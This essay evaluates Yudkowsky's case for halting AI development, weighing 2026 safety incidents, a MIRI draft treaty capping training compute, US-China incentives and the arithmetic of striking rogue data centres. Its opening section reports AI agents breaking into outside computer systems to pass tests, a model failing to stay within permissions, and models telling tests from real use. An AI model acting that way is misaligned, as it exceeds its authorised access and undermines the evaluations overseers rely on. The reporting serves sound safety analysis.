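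Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were set up incorrectly and the connection was real. According to Kumari, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had become focused on solving a security test.

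These incidents show that an AI can pursue a narrow goal well beyond what its developers intended, which is part of what Yudkowsky warned about, though they don't show that the models wanted to harm anyone. The companies also learned from them. Anthropic added situations based on real incidents to its alignment tests, which is what people who believe in learning from small failures would hope to see.

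But the learning was slow. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed an incident from January 2026. The company found it only in August, even though the evidence had been in its own records all along. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

In September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. The tests caught the problem and OpenAI acted on the result, but one of the world's leading developers had still trained a flagship model that it could not trust to stay within its instructions.

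A model can be better behaved and more dangerous at the same time. *Section 4a*, which summarizes part of an earlier system card, quotes Anthropic as calling Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model "by a significant margin" and also probably its greatest alignment-related risk. If a new model misbehaves half as often but can do ten times as much damage when it does, the expected damage is five times greater. Alignment therefore has to improve quickly just to keep the risk from growing.

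Anthropic's rating also depends on more than good alignment. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, that experience with earlier models makes hidden misalignment less likely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm. These are sensible reasons to think current models are safe enough to use. But a superintelligence would have strong covert capabilities almost by definition, and the argument from earlier models assumes the continuity that Yudkowsky disputes. Anthropic itself lists the possibility of sudden changes with scale as a limitation.

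Outsiders have not been able to check much of this. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's case on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions. METR (2026) also tested Opus 5.5 before its release, but only to judge how it might affect the pace of AI research, not whether it was aligned. METR's researchers have had much better access since October, so later reviews may be more informative.

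It is also unclear whether the companies would be as cautious as MIRI's policy staff thought the plan required. In October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for each major launch, resigned because he thought the companies were not being nearly careful enough. Zvi notes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson was not even especially worried about extinction. Zvi considers Anthropic's safety culture better by comparison, but still inadequate.

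### How fast capabilities have grown

METR measures an AI's capabilities by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the AI can complete half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* of January 2026 put GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes. By May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the most its tasks could reliably measure. That is a more than 270-fold increase in about three years.

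AI is also starting to contribute to its own development. Anthropic says that Claude leads 26% of its AI development work, a figure one critic uses against the company in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. This does not mean that progress is 26% faster or that a quarter of the researchers are unnecessary. In the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic says that the model is far from able to replace its scientists and engineers, and that AI has not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of development.

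METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) suggests that Anthropic may be closer to a danger point than it admits. The review agrees that the models of mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. If so, superintelligence may be nearer than the earlier rate of progress would suggest, leaving alignment researchers less time.

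Automation should speed up alignment research too, but perhaps not by as much as capabilities research. Chen and colleagues could test hundreds of ideas because each one needed only half an hour of training. Some of the more serious faults may appear only when an agent works for days, so researchers would need many long runs to test a remedy. Developers can usually find out more quickly whether a model has become more capable.

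There is no common unit for comparing progress in alignment with progress in capabilities. Researchers can measure how often a model flatters its users, but not how close they are to aligning a superintelligence. Zvi argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that alignment techniques are improving but capabilities are improving faster, so the risk keeps rising. The change in Anthropic's rating fits his view, although the company attributed it to greater uncertainty and did not say that its models had become less aligned.

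### Which premises have held up

Yudkowsky's claim that capabilities are ahead of alignment looks stronger than it did in 2023. Models can now work independently for hours, but their developers still cannot reliably keep them within their instructions. It is harder to say whether capabilities are "vastly, vastly" ahead, because alignment methods have also improved and developers have found some failures before releasing the models.

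Yudkowsky's claim that no developer has a workable plan looks a little weaker now, because the plan he dismissed has defined stages and Anthropic has had some success with an early one. However, nobody has shown that the later stages would work, and Bowkis and colleagues worry most about those where people could not recognise a wrong answer.

The thirty-year estimate has become much less useful because it was based on how fast people had worked. Suppose the remaining research would take people thirty years, but AI agents can do the easily measured part a hundred times faster. The whole job would take a little over three years if that part is 90% of the work, but about fifteen if it is only half, and even faster agents could not bring it below fifteen. Yudkowsky could still be right about how long the work will take, but only if most of it consists of judgements that AI cannot speed up.

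The evidence on the first critical try is less clear. Developers have learned useful lessons from failures that killed nobody, which favours his critics. But some models can distinguish tests from real use, so those lessons may not apply to a system with much more to gain by deceiving its developers.

No result on present systems can settle the claim about superintelligence, because people could still stop every model that researchers have tested. A good result might mean that the model is aligned, or only that it is too weak or too well supervised to act on the wrong goals. Bad results do not prove Yudkowsky right either. An AI that breaks into a computer to pass a test has ignored a limit, but this does not show that a more capable AI would have any reason to kill everyone. A forecaster of the kind Chen and colleagues propose could help narrow the disagreement before anyone builds a superintelligence,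 but in August 2026 they still listed it as future work.

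## Whether a worldwide cap on training could be agreed and kept

Nobody can yet show that alignment will be ready in time, so it matters a great deal whether governments could stop the race to superintelligence and keep it stopped. Yudkowsky spent three paragraphs on this in TIME. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI expanded the idea into a draft agreement of fifteen articles. The draft is much easier to test because it specifies numbers, deadlines and inspectors.

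### From a list to a treaty

Yudkowsky did not say how large a training run or GPU cluster had to be before governments should shut it down. The draft gives figures, measuring hardware in units based on Nvidia's H100 chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| The op-ed (2023) | The draft agreement (2025) |
|---|---|
| Stop all large training runs and cap the rest | Ban runs above 10^24 FLOP; approve and monitor runs above 10^22 |
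| Lower the cap as methods improve | Let a technical body change the limits, and ban most research that improves the methods |
| Shut down all large GPU clusters | Put every cluster larger than 16 H100s in a monitored site, where it can go on running existing models |
| Track all GPUs sold | Find the chips that already exist, and follow new ones from the factory to the data centre |
| Keep the work from moving abroad | Normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement |

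Scher and colleagues propose a training limit low enough that DeepSeek's V3 model, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, would exceed it. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models were already above the limit. People could keep using those models but could add no more than 10^23 FLOP of further training to them. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs, and they describe their numbers as guesses for negotiators to revise.

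A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show its code and data to inspectors first. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, after checking that it used only methods on an approved list.

Governments would have 120 days to register their large clusters and move them into declared sites. Inspectors there would have to tell whether the chips were running an old model or training a new one. One way would be to check the cabling. With 2025 methods, chips training a model together must exchange far more data than chips only running one, so a site with slow connections between its chips can run models but not train them. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

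Yudkowsky wanted to shut the large clusters down, so letting them run is a big concession. It would spare the many people and businesses that already depend on AI, and would make the agreement easier to accept. But every member would keep the means to break the agreement. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories, a country that changed its mind might need a decade or more to rebuild them. With the chips intact, it could expel the inspectors and start training. By the draft's figures, a site with 100,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in under three hours. A run a thousand times larger would take it about four months, so other countries would have only that long to respond.

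The United States and China would be the first members of the council in charge, and each could veto its decisions. The head of the technical body could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

### The arithmetic of a falling cap

Yudkowsky wanted the cap to fall over the years to offset better methods. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, the time it takes to fall a hundredfold, from 10^24 FLOP to 10^22, is

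t = ln 100 / ln g

At g = 3, the rate of progress Scher and colleagues use, this takes about 4.2 years. At twice that rate, g = 6, it would take about 2.6 years.

A hundredfold fall in the compute needed to train a given model matters because nobody monitors training below 10^22 FLOP, and a cluster small enough to escape registration can reach that level quickly. If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, about 40% of its maximum at the usual 16-bit precision, sixteen of them would need 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues assume less precise and therefore faster arithmetic, and get about a week and two years. So the owner of a small cluster today would need about two to five years to carry out a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP. After four years of threefold annual improvement, the same owner could train an equally capable model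 in one to three weeks, without exceeding any limit or telling anyone.

Governments could respond by lowering the cap, as Yudkowsky proposed, but they would also have to lower the number of chips people may keep at home or in an office. At the threefold rate, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall below one chip after two and a half years. After ten years, a capability that now takes 10^24 FLOP would take about 1.7 × 10^19, which one H100 could perform in half a day. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

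That is why they want to ban the research. Without a ban, the cap might be useful for only a few years, whereas Yudkowsky thought alignment could take thirty. For the hundredfold gap between the two limits to last thirty years, efficiency could improve by no more than about 17% a year, compared with 200% a year at the threefold rate. The ban would therefore have to eliminate about six-sevenths of normal progress, measured in doublings, for three decades. If the limits were lowered along the way, the ban could let through somewhat more progress.

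Scher and colleagues take the threefold figure from a study of language models. Matthew Barnett used an estimate for computer vision, in which the computation needed halves every nine months. That is about a 2.5-fold reduction a year, which would close the gap in five years instead of four. This difference matters less than the fact that both estimates are averages. The language-model study found that the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's chatbots, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another invention of that size would cut the five-year run on sixteen chips to about eight months, perhaps before inspectors knew about the invention. AI systems also do some of this research now, so future progress may be faster than the past averages.

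### Banning the research

The research ban would cover better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many small sites, and better AI chips. Work on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal if it did not make AI more capable in general. Governments would have to stop people from doing, funding, publishing or teaching the forbidden work.

Scher and colleagues think monitoring AI researchers is feasible because few people can do the work. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. American and Chinese officials could interview them, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. Governments could also find the researchers other jobs. In 1994 an international centre began paying former Soviet nuclear scientists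 to do peaceful research, so that they would not sell their skills to countries that wanted a bomb.

Those numbers describe the people who build the largest models today. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have a basic technical knowledge of AI. Any of them might come up with a banned idea, perhaps with only a small experiment. The ban would probably still slow progress a great deal, because most researchers want a legal job and a publication record, and because an idea nobody can publish spreads slowly. It is much less certain that the ban could hold improvement to 17% a year.

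A ban on publishing machine-learning research would also face a legal problem in the United States. Since 1946, American law has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. Scher and colleagues offer this as a precedent but admit that its constitutionality is unresolved. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could settle the question. A ban on publishing machine-learning research would affect far more people than the nuclear rule does and would certainly be challenged in court.

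### Finding the chips

Large data centres are hard to hide. One H100 uses about as much electricity as the average American home, so 100,000 of them need as much as a city, and satellites can see the transmission lines that supply it. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every aluminium smelter to check that none secretly houses a data centre.

Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a cluster of 100,000 chips and could probably find one of 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult. Under their schedule, governments would monitor clusters above 10,000 chips on the first day, above 1,000 by the tenth, above 100 by the hundredth, and the rest within two years. That is hard to reconcile with an article in the same draft that gives governments 120 days to find them all. The delay in monitoring smaller clusters is less serious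 than it looks, since most AI chips are in a small number of very large sites.

But the danger comes from the number of chips that stay hidden, even if they are a small share of the total. Scher and colleagues believe that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If only 1,000 stayed hidden, they could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days. A run a hundred times larger would take more than three years, so a secret project with 1,000 chips could break the agreement quickly but would struggle to match the biggest companies. More efficient training methods would gradually remove that protection, since a hundredfold improvement would let 1,000 chips do what once took 100,000.

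New chips are easier to control because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. China is building its own supply chain, but inspectors would know which factories to watch. Taiwan could not easily become an ordinary member of a treaty led by China. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet accepts international inspections under a separate arrangement with the United States.

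The hardest case is a government that hides its own chips. A member that suspected another of cheating could ask for a challenge inspection, and the suspect would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and China and the United States would both sit on it. The two countries most capable of building a superintelligence in secret could therefore each block inspections of their own territory.

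Scher and colleagues rely on spies and whistleblowers to make up for this. Both countries would run their own intelligence operations and receive everything the technical body knew, and members would offer asylum to anyone who exposed a violation. A veto would also arouse suspicion, though a government might have an innocent reason for one, such as protecting military secrets. The agreement makes no exception for armed forces, but it allows less intrusive monitoring of sensitive sites, and a government that wanted to cheat would presumably do so at one of them.

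### Progress without a large training run

A cap on training does not limit the computation a model uses to answer questions. Since OpenAI released its first "reasoning" models in 2024, developers have been able to get better answers from a model by letting it work on each question for longer. This requires no new training run, and the draft would let developers keep the chips.

Scher and colleagues accepted this risk because the models of August 2025 did not seem capable enough to help much in creating a superintelligence. If a model could substantially automate AI research, they wrote, governments would have to control how people used it as well as how they trained it, which would be more invasive. They thought it was much easier to verify that nobody was training a new AI than to verify that an existing one was not doing forbidden research.

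That assumption looks weaker now. Anthropic says that Claude leads about a quarter of its AI development work, and METR thinks it plausible that Anthropic's models have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. If governments signed the draft today, the data centres they left running would contain models that can do some of the newly banned research. To enforce the ban, inspectors would have to read what people asked the models to do, which would seriously intrude on privacy, or governments would have to withdraw the most capable models, which would make the agreement much less appealing.

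A different way of building AI would be an even bigger problem. Counting chips works because today's methods need thousands of them. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would fail if a method that needed far fewer succeeded. They would let the technical body extend the research ban to other approaches, such as AI modelled on the brain, but a few people doing banned research on ordinary computers would be very hard to find.

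Scher and colleagues thought their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025, and warned that waiting would weaken it. That seems right, at least for the first several years, because large clusters are visible, few factories make the chips, and most researchers would obey the law. I am less confident about the third decade, when the agreement would depend almost entirely on nobody having discovered how to train powerful models with far less computing power.

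### When rivals would want to agree

Even if the technical problems are manageable, the United States and China would have to want the agreement, and keep wanting it when one of them saw a chance to cheat. Whether they would depends heavily on how dangerous they think superintelligence is.

Suppose, for illustration, that a government values a world without superintelligence at 100, building one safely before its rival at 160, its rival safely building one first at 20, and extinction at 0. If both race, each has an equal chance of winning. The table gives one government's expected result under two beliefs about the risk that a superintelligence kills everyone, whoever builds it.

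| | It believes the risk is 10% | It believes the risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 100 | 100 |
| It builds, the rival holds back | 144 | 80 |
| The rival builds, it holds back | 18 | 10 |
| Both race | 81 | 45 |

If both governments believe the risk is 10%, they would prefer a world where everyone holds back to a race, but each does better by building, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which a promise alone will not solve. If they believe the risk is 50%, a government that expects its rival to hold back does best by holding back too. Cheating stops being attractive once the believed risk passes 37.5%. If victory were worth 500 instead of 160, the believed risk would have to pass 80%.

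Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to motivate an agreement. In this example, that risk is a good reason to sign one, but it is not enough to make a government keep it without inspections. The inspections can miss more cheats when governments believe the risk is higher. If a government that is caught cheating has to stop and ends up with 80, inspectors must catch more than 69% of cheats to make cheating a bad bet at a believed risk of 10%, but only 38% at a believed risk of 30%.

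Fear alone does not produce an agreement, though. Even at 50%, a government that expects its rival to race does better by racing (45) than by holding back (10). Each side has to believe in the danger and believe that the other side does too. Yudkowsky argued in an addendum to the TIME article that if several powers came to believe that a large training run might kill everyone, they would not think it in their interest to let another country proceed, even if the belief were false.

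Each government has reason to doubt the other's stated fears about AI, because a government that wanted to win the AI race could exaggerate its fears in the hope that its rival would slow down. Public statements are therefore poor evidence of what a government believes, and opening a data centre to foreign inspectors is much better evidence.

Governments that fear AI but do not trust each other have alternatives to a halt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a halt with three of them: the United States could run a national project to build advanced AI first and then control everyone else's, governments could leave development to companies with light regulation, or countries could slow each other down by threatening sabotage. (Peter Barnett of MIRI is not the Matthew Barnett who opposes an indefinite pause.)

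Mutual sabotage needs no treaty and very little goodwill, but it works only if each country can see what its rivals are doing and interfere with it. Security at the AI projects would have to keep out terrorists while still letting in foreign spies, which is a difficult balance. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high under both mutual sabotage and an American national project, and low under a halt. These ratings are their judgement, and the low one assumes that countries join the halt. Forcing an unwilling country to comply might be as dangerous as sabotage.

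The draft would let the remaining countries own large clusters and buy chips, under supervision, only if they joined. That would appeal to a country that wants to use AI, but it would do little to persuade one that already had the chips and wanted to build a superintelligence.

### The nuclear precedent

Supporters of a halt often point to nuclear weapons as a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies, but they cooperated to stop other countries from getting the bomb because neither wanted a nuclear war. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties. Far fewer countries have nuclear weapons today than many people had expected.

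The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has failed several times. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea signed, withdrew and built them too. The world survived these failures, but if Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence, it would not survive one failure of a halt on training. A halt would therefore have to work better than the most successful arms-control treaty. If it needs to last only twenty or thirty years, though, a record of four new nuclear powers in more than half a century is less discouraging than if it must hold perfectly forever.

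A particular worry is that a country could withdraw, as North Korea did from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a country that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and first surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. A country leaving to build a superintelligence would have no reason to comply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice. They mention stronger ones, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

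Critics also object that governments agreed to nuclear arms control after seeing what the weapons could do. By 1970, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, governments had seen the destruction of Hiroshima and the near miss of the Cuban Missile Crisis. AI has caused no deaths on the scale of Hiroshima. There will never be a cap if governments wait for a catastrophe before acting and the first one kills everyone.

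As precedents for acting earlier, Scher and colleagues cite the international ban on lasers designed to blind soldiers and the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on voluntary limits to experiments with recombinant DNA. Neither is very reassuring. No country expected blinding lasers to make it the world's dominant power, and the biologists were restricting their most dangerous experiments, not giving up the main goal of their industry. A better hope is that AI will provide a frightening but survivable demonstration of its dangers. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a small demonstration of this kind, and it led to pauses at OpenAI and a change of tone at Anthropic, but not to a treaty.

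The Non-Proliferation Treaty also let the countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them, whereas a halt on AI would require the most from those furthest ahead. Closer precedents are the treaties in which rivals limited their own weapons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the great naval powers scrap dozens of their largest ships. The START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to retire more than 4,000 warheads each, and allowed hundreds of inspections in its first few years. In 1987 the same two countries agreed to give up nearly all their intermediate-range nuclear missiles, and the agreement lasted until the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating.

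The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union lasted nearly 32 years from its signing in 1987, slightly longer than Yudkowsky's estimate of how long alignment might take. It shows that bitter rivals can give up valuable weapons for decades, though it provided for only thirteen years of inspections. But missiles are easier to count than ideas, and neither country thought that breaking the treaty would let it rule the world.

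### The politics at the end of 2026

Public support for stopping has grown since the op-ed. Scher and colleagues report that tens of thousands of people signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The statement is much closer to Yudkowsky's position than the 2023 letter was, because the prohibition would end when its conditions were met rather than after six months. But it does not specify how much computation to allow, who would inspect the data centres, or what to do about a country that refused.

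Yudkowsky wrote in 2026 that surveys seem to show most people think superintelligence is a terrible idea, but he gave no figures. Even a large majority would be weaker support for a cap than it sounds, because opposing superintelligence in a survey doesn't mean agreeing to go without better AI for thirty years.

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. In September 2026, after President Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions". The two countries were due to hold their next exchange by November. China's statement used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's "China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation".

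This resembles the early stages of the path Scher and colleagues suggest. They would start with joint declarations and research on verification, then add secure channels between officials, confidential reports on powerful systems, and advance notice of major training runs. The two countries would negotiate a cap only after that. An incident channel is useful because it gives officials practice in sharing unwelcome news, but it does not limit anyone's training.

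Domestic policy is further from a halt. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors that no court can enforce. The Associated Press called it a promise to "self-police" in "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development". Trump promised the same day never to hold the technology back, according to the agency's "Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution". In terms of the example above, a government that talks like this thinks either that the risk is small or that victory is worth a great deal. Either way, it would want very good inspections before trusting an agreement, and it has little reason to start negotiating one.

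Such a government might accept Barnett and Scher's proposal to build an "off switch", which they define as the technical and legal ability to halt AI development if leaders ever decide to. Governments could find out where the chips are, set up hotlines and develop chips that report how they are used, all without agreeing that a halt is necessary. Scher and colleagues expect secure monitoring built into the chips to take two to five years to develop, so a government that waited until its leaders were frightened would have to rely on inspectors and cameras.

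Yudkowsky did not expect any of this to happen. In his 31 March 2023 addendum to the TIME article, he wrote, "I expect that we all die." He allowed only that a coalition of nuclear powers could do something extraordinary if enough people one day decided they did not want to die.

By 2026 Yudkowsky sounded more hopeful. He recalled a conversation about a proposed American ban on new data centres, in which he had pointed out that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from a data centre abroad. The proposal's supporters later added a ban on exporting GPUs to countries without similar rules. Yudkowsky was amazed that his words might have had any effect, and wrote that politicians were sometimes a lot more sensible than he had expected. He now wrote that a dangerous technology could be controlled without a global tyranny, though "not easily, not trivially", but he did not say how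 likely he thought this was.

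## When force would be used, and whether the threat makes sense

A halt that covered every country but one would leave that country free to build a superintelligence. Yudkowsky addressed this problem in TIME in a few sentences about intelligence reports, airstrikes and nuclear war. People have argued ever since about whether those sentences call for violence. But they also describe a policy, and readers can work out when it would apply and whether it would do more good than harm.

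### What governments would have to be willing to do

Yudkowsky began with a condition. Governments should act if intelligence says that a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster. The country does not have to train a dangerous model on it, or even plan to. (He had just called for an end to large clusters, so he presumably meant a large one here too.)

Acting this early makes sense if there will be no second chance. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, destroying the building may achieve nothing, because copies of the model can survive elsewhere. Diplomats also have months to negotiate while the site is under construction and can't hurt anyone. But it is hard to tell from a half-finished data centre what its owner intends to do. One early critic imagined Uganda building an AI to cure a disease among its people, and foreigners bombing the project under a treaty Uganda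 had never signed. Only Yudkowsky's tentative exception for biology might have spared it.

He did not say which governments would act, but the context suggests the members of the agreement, especially the "allied nuclear countries" he mentioned in the next paragraph. He wrote that they should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", so the target is a single facility. He listed no sanctions or other steps to try first, so a reader could easily take the airstrike for the first response.

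He also told governments to be "less scared of a shooting conflict between nations than of the moratorium being violated". He said they should announce that preventing extinction by AI takes priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that they will accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

The op-ed's ranking of extinction as worse than nuclear war is hard to dispute, since a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. But governments have to choose between risks, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction is not obviously worse than an even chance of nuclear war. Yudkowsky accepted "some" risk of nuclear war without saying how much. He also wrote of reducing the risk of large training runs, which is the same as reducing the risk of extinction only if such a run is very likely to kill everyone. He thought it was, or soon would be. Someone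 who thinks most such runs would be harmless has much less reason to accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent them.

The sentence about nuclear exchange left it unclear who would fire the nuclear weapons. In his addendum of 31 March, Yudkowsky explained that he meant the other side. The allies would use conventional weapons and keep the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. But he confirmed that they should destroy the data centre even if its owner threatened to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

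### Why say it in advance

A threat to bomb data centres must be public to deter anyone. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, a 2026 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that force should be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". A government that knows exactly what would provoke a strike can choose not to provoke one, so if the policy works as he intends, no strikes will take place.

Yudkowsky's example is North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he thinks diplomats should tell it, sincerely, that it is terrifying the United States and China, and that the two countries will destroy the data centre with conventional weapons unless North Korea shuts it down. If diplomacy fails, he thinks they should carry out the threat. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, because that "wouldn't end well for them".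 Even if it might, he would not let fear of its bombs undo an arrangement that protects everyone on Earth.

His guess about North Korea is plausible. Its government would survive losing one building, but almost certainly not starting a nuclear war. Nuclear powers have also put up with serious conventional attacks. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian strategic bombers at their bases, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But North Korea would have to believe that the attack would stop at the data centre. If its leaders thought the strike was the start of an invasion, they would have much less to lose by using nuclear weapons.

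Yudkowsky supports his case for plain speaking with two wars that he thinks began partly because a dictator misread a warning. Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 fits well, since the American ambassador had told him shortly before that her government took no position on his border dispute. The German invasion of Poland in 1939 fits less well. Yudkowsky repeats a view that Hitler mistook polite diplomatic language for weakness, but Britain had publicly promised to defend Poland. That warning was clear enough, and it failed because Hitler did not believe it. His foreign minister told him that the British were bluffing, which seemed plausible after they had given way over Czechoslovakia the year before.

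The main difficulty in the addendum's own example is also whether the threat is believed. Britain, the United States and China confront Russia over a data centre on its territory. Russia threatens to answer any strike with nuclear weapons, expecting the allies to back down. They strike anyway, because they think the data centre will otherwise kill them. Yudkowsky wanted the allies to explain their position well in advance so that Russia would not make this mistake. If Russia believed them, it would give up the data centre, since nobody would choose nuclear war to keep one. But Russia would have good reason to pretend not to believe them for as long as possible.

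The critic who imagined the Ugandan project was much more pessimistic about threats. In the critic's example, Xi Jinping tells the United States to dismantle OpenAI within six months or face airstrikes on Silicon Valley. The critic put the chance that Washington would comply at under 1%, because it would suspect a bluff and fear that giving in once would invite further demands. It would probably hide its data centres and speed up its AI research in the hope of finding a defence. After six months, China would have to back down or risk a nuclear war, and AI would be more dangerous than before.

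That is a convincing account of what would happen if one rival ordered another to disarm. The North Korean case differs because the countries making the threat would already have stopped their own large training runs, so North Korea would lose no ground to them by complying. The critic replied that even a treaty with many members is an ultimatum to a nuclear power that won't join. This is true, and it matters a great deal which power it is. North Korea depends on China and is nowhere near building the best AI. An American-led coalition that threatened China would be in almost exactly the position the critic described.

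### When a strike would save lives

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the estimate of the danger. Suppose a cluster has a chance p of killing all 8 billion people alive. A strike would prevent this, but it has a chance q of starting a war that kills N people. Counting only deaths, the strike is better when

p > qN / 8 billion

If q is 30% and the war would kill two billion people, the threshold is 7.5%. It varies widely with the assumptions:

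| Chance that the strike starts a war | War kills 100 million | War kills 2 billion | War kills 5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.06% | 1.25% | 3.1% |
| 30% | 0.4% | 7.5% | 19% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 22.5% | 56% |

The threshold can never be higher than q, because a war cannot kill more than everyone. By this calculation, someone who thinks the cluster is more likely to kill everyone than the strike is to start a war should favour the strike, however many people the war would kill. Giving weight to people not yet born lowers the threshold further. If together they counted as much as everyone alive today, and only extinction would prevent their lives, the threshold would fall from 7.5% to 3.75%.

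Here p is the risk of extinction from the one cluster that would be bombed, so a 10% risk from AI as a whole would not necessarily justify the strike. If that 10% were spread evenly over twenty independent projects, each would carry only about half a percent, far below the 7.5% threshold. A supporter of the strike can answer that under a halt there would not be twenty projects. The rogue cluster might be the only place where anyone could build a superintelligence, in which case it would carry most of the remaining risk.

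Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* treated the United States and China as the relevant case and argued that an airstrike by either on the other's data centre would start a war, "full stop". That makes war certain (q = 100%), so if it killed two billion people, the threshold would be 25%. Some readers of the op-ed who put the risk from AI below 20% called bombing Chinese data centres suicidal, and by this reckoning they were right to oppose it. They also accepted that the plan could make sense for someone as certain of doom as Yudkowsky. With the risk at 99%, he should favour the strike even if war were certain, unless the war would kill more than 7.9 billion people.

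The word "suicidal" suggests another problem with the calculation, which counts all deaths equally. Governments care most about their own citizens, and retaliation would fall on the country that carried out the strike. If the war would kill 80% of that country's people, its own threshold is 0.8q, which is 24% when q is 30% and 80% when war is certain. A strike could therefore be worth it for the world even if no sensible president would order it.

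The calculation is too favourable to a strike in other ways as well:

- **The intelligence may be false.** The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that did not exist. If there is only a 60% chance that the cluster is real, a threshold of 7.5% rises to 12.5%. The same critic pointed out that an AI that wanted a nuclear war would not need to build a cluster in a nuclear-armed country. It could simply fake the evidence for one. A hostile government could do that too.
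- **The strike may only delay the project.** The country could rebuild its cluster somewhere less visible. If the strike removes only a quarter of the danger, the threshold becomes 30%, and combined with the doubtful intelligence it becomes 50%. The allies might also have to strike again. Three strikes that each carry a 30% chance of war carry a 66% chance between them.
- **The other side may hold a different p.** A government that puts the danger at 1% will see an unprovoked attack on a harmless building, which makes retaliation more likely. A rule that lets frightened governments strike also gives the decision to whichever of them is the most frightened. If ten governments each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that some cluster had to go, there would be a 40% chance of at least one mistaken attack.

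Yudkowsky partly admitted the last problem, since he wanted the allies to announce their position even if they were wrong about the danger. That is sound advice for avoiding a misunderstanding, but it also means his policy could lead to a nuclear war over a data center that would never have hurt anyone, even if every government acted sincerely.

### Threats that are worth making but not worth carrying out

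Deterrence also complicates the arithmetic in Yudkowsky's favor. Suppose p is only 5%, below the threshold of 7.5%. If the country went ahead, leaving the cluster alone would lead to an expected 400 million deaths and bombing it would lead to 600 million, so the allies should not bomb it.

But suppose there is a 50% chance that the country builds the cluster if nobody objects, and only a 5% chance if the allies threaten to destroy it. The expected loss is 200 million lives without a threat and 30 million with a threat that the allies always carry out. So the threat saves lives on average, even though carrying it out would always cost lives.

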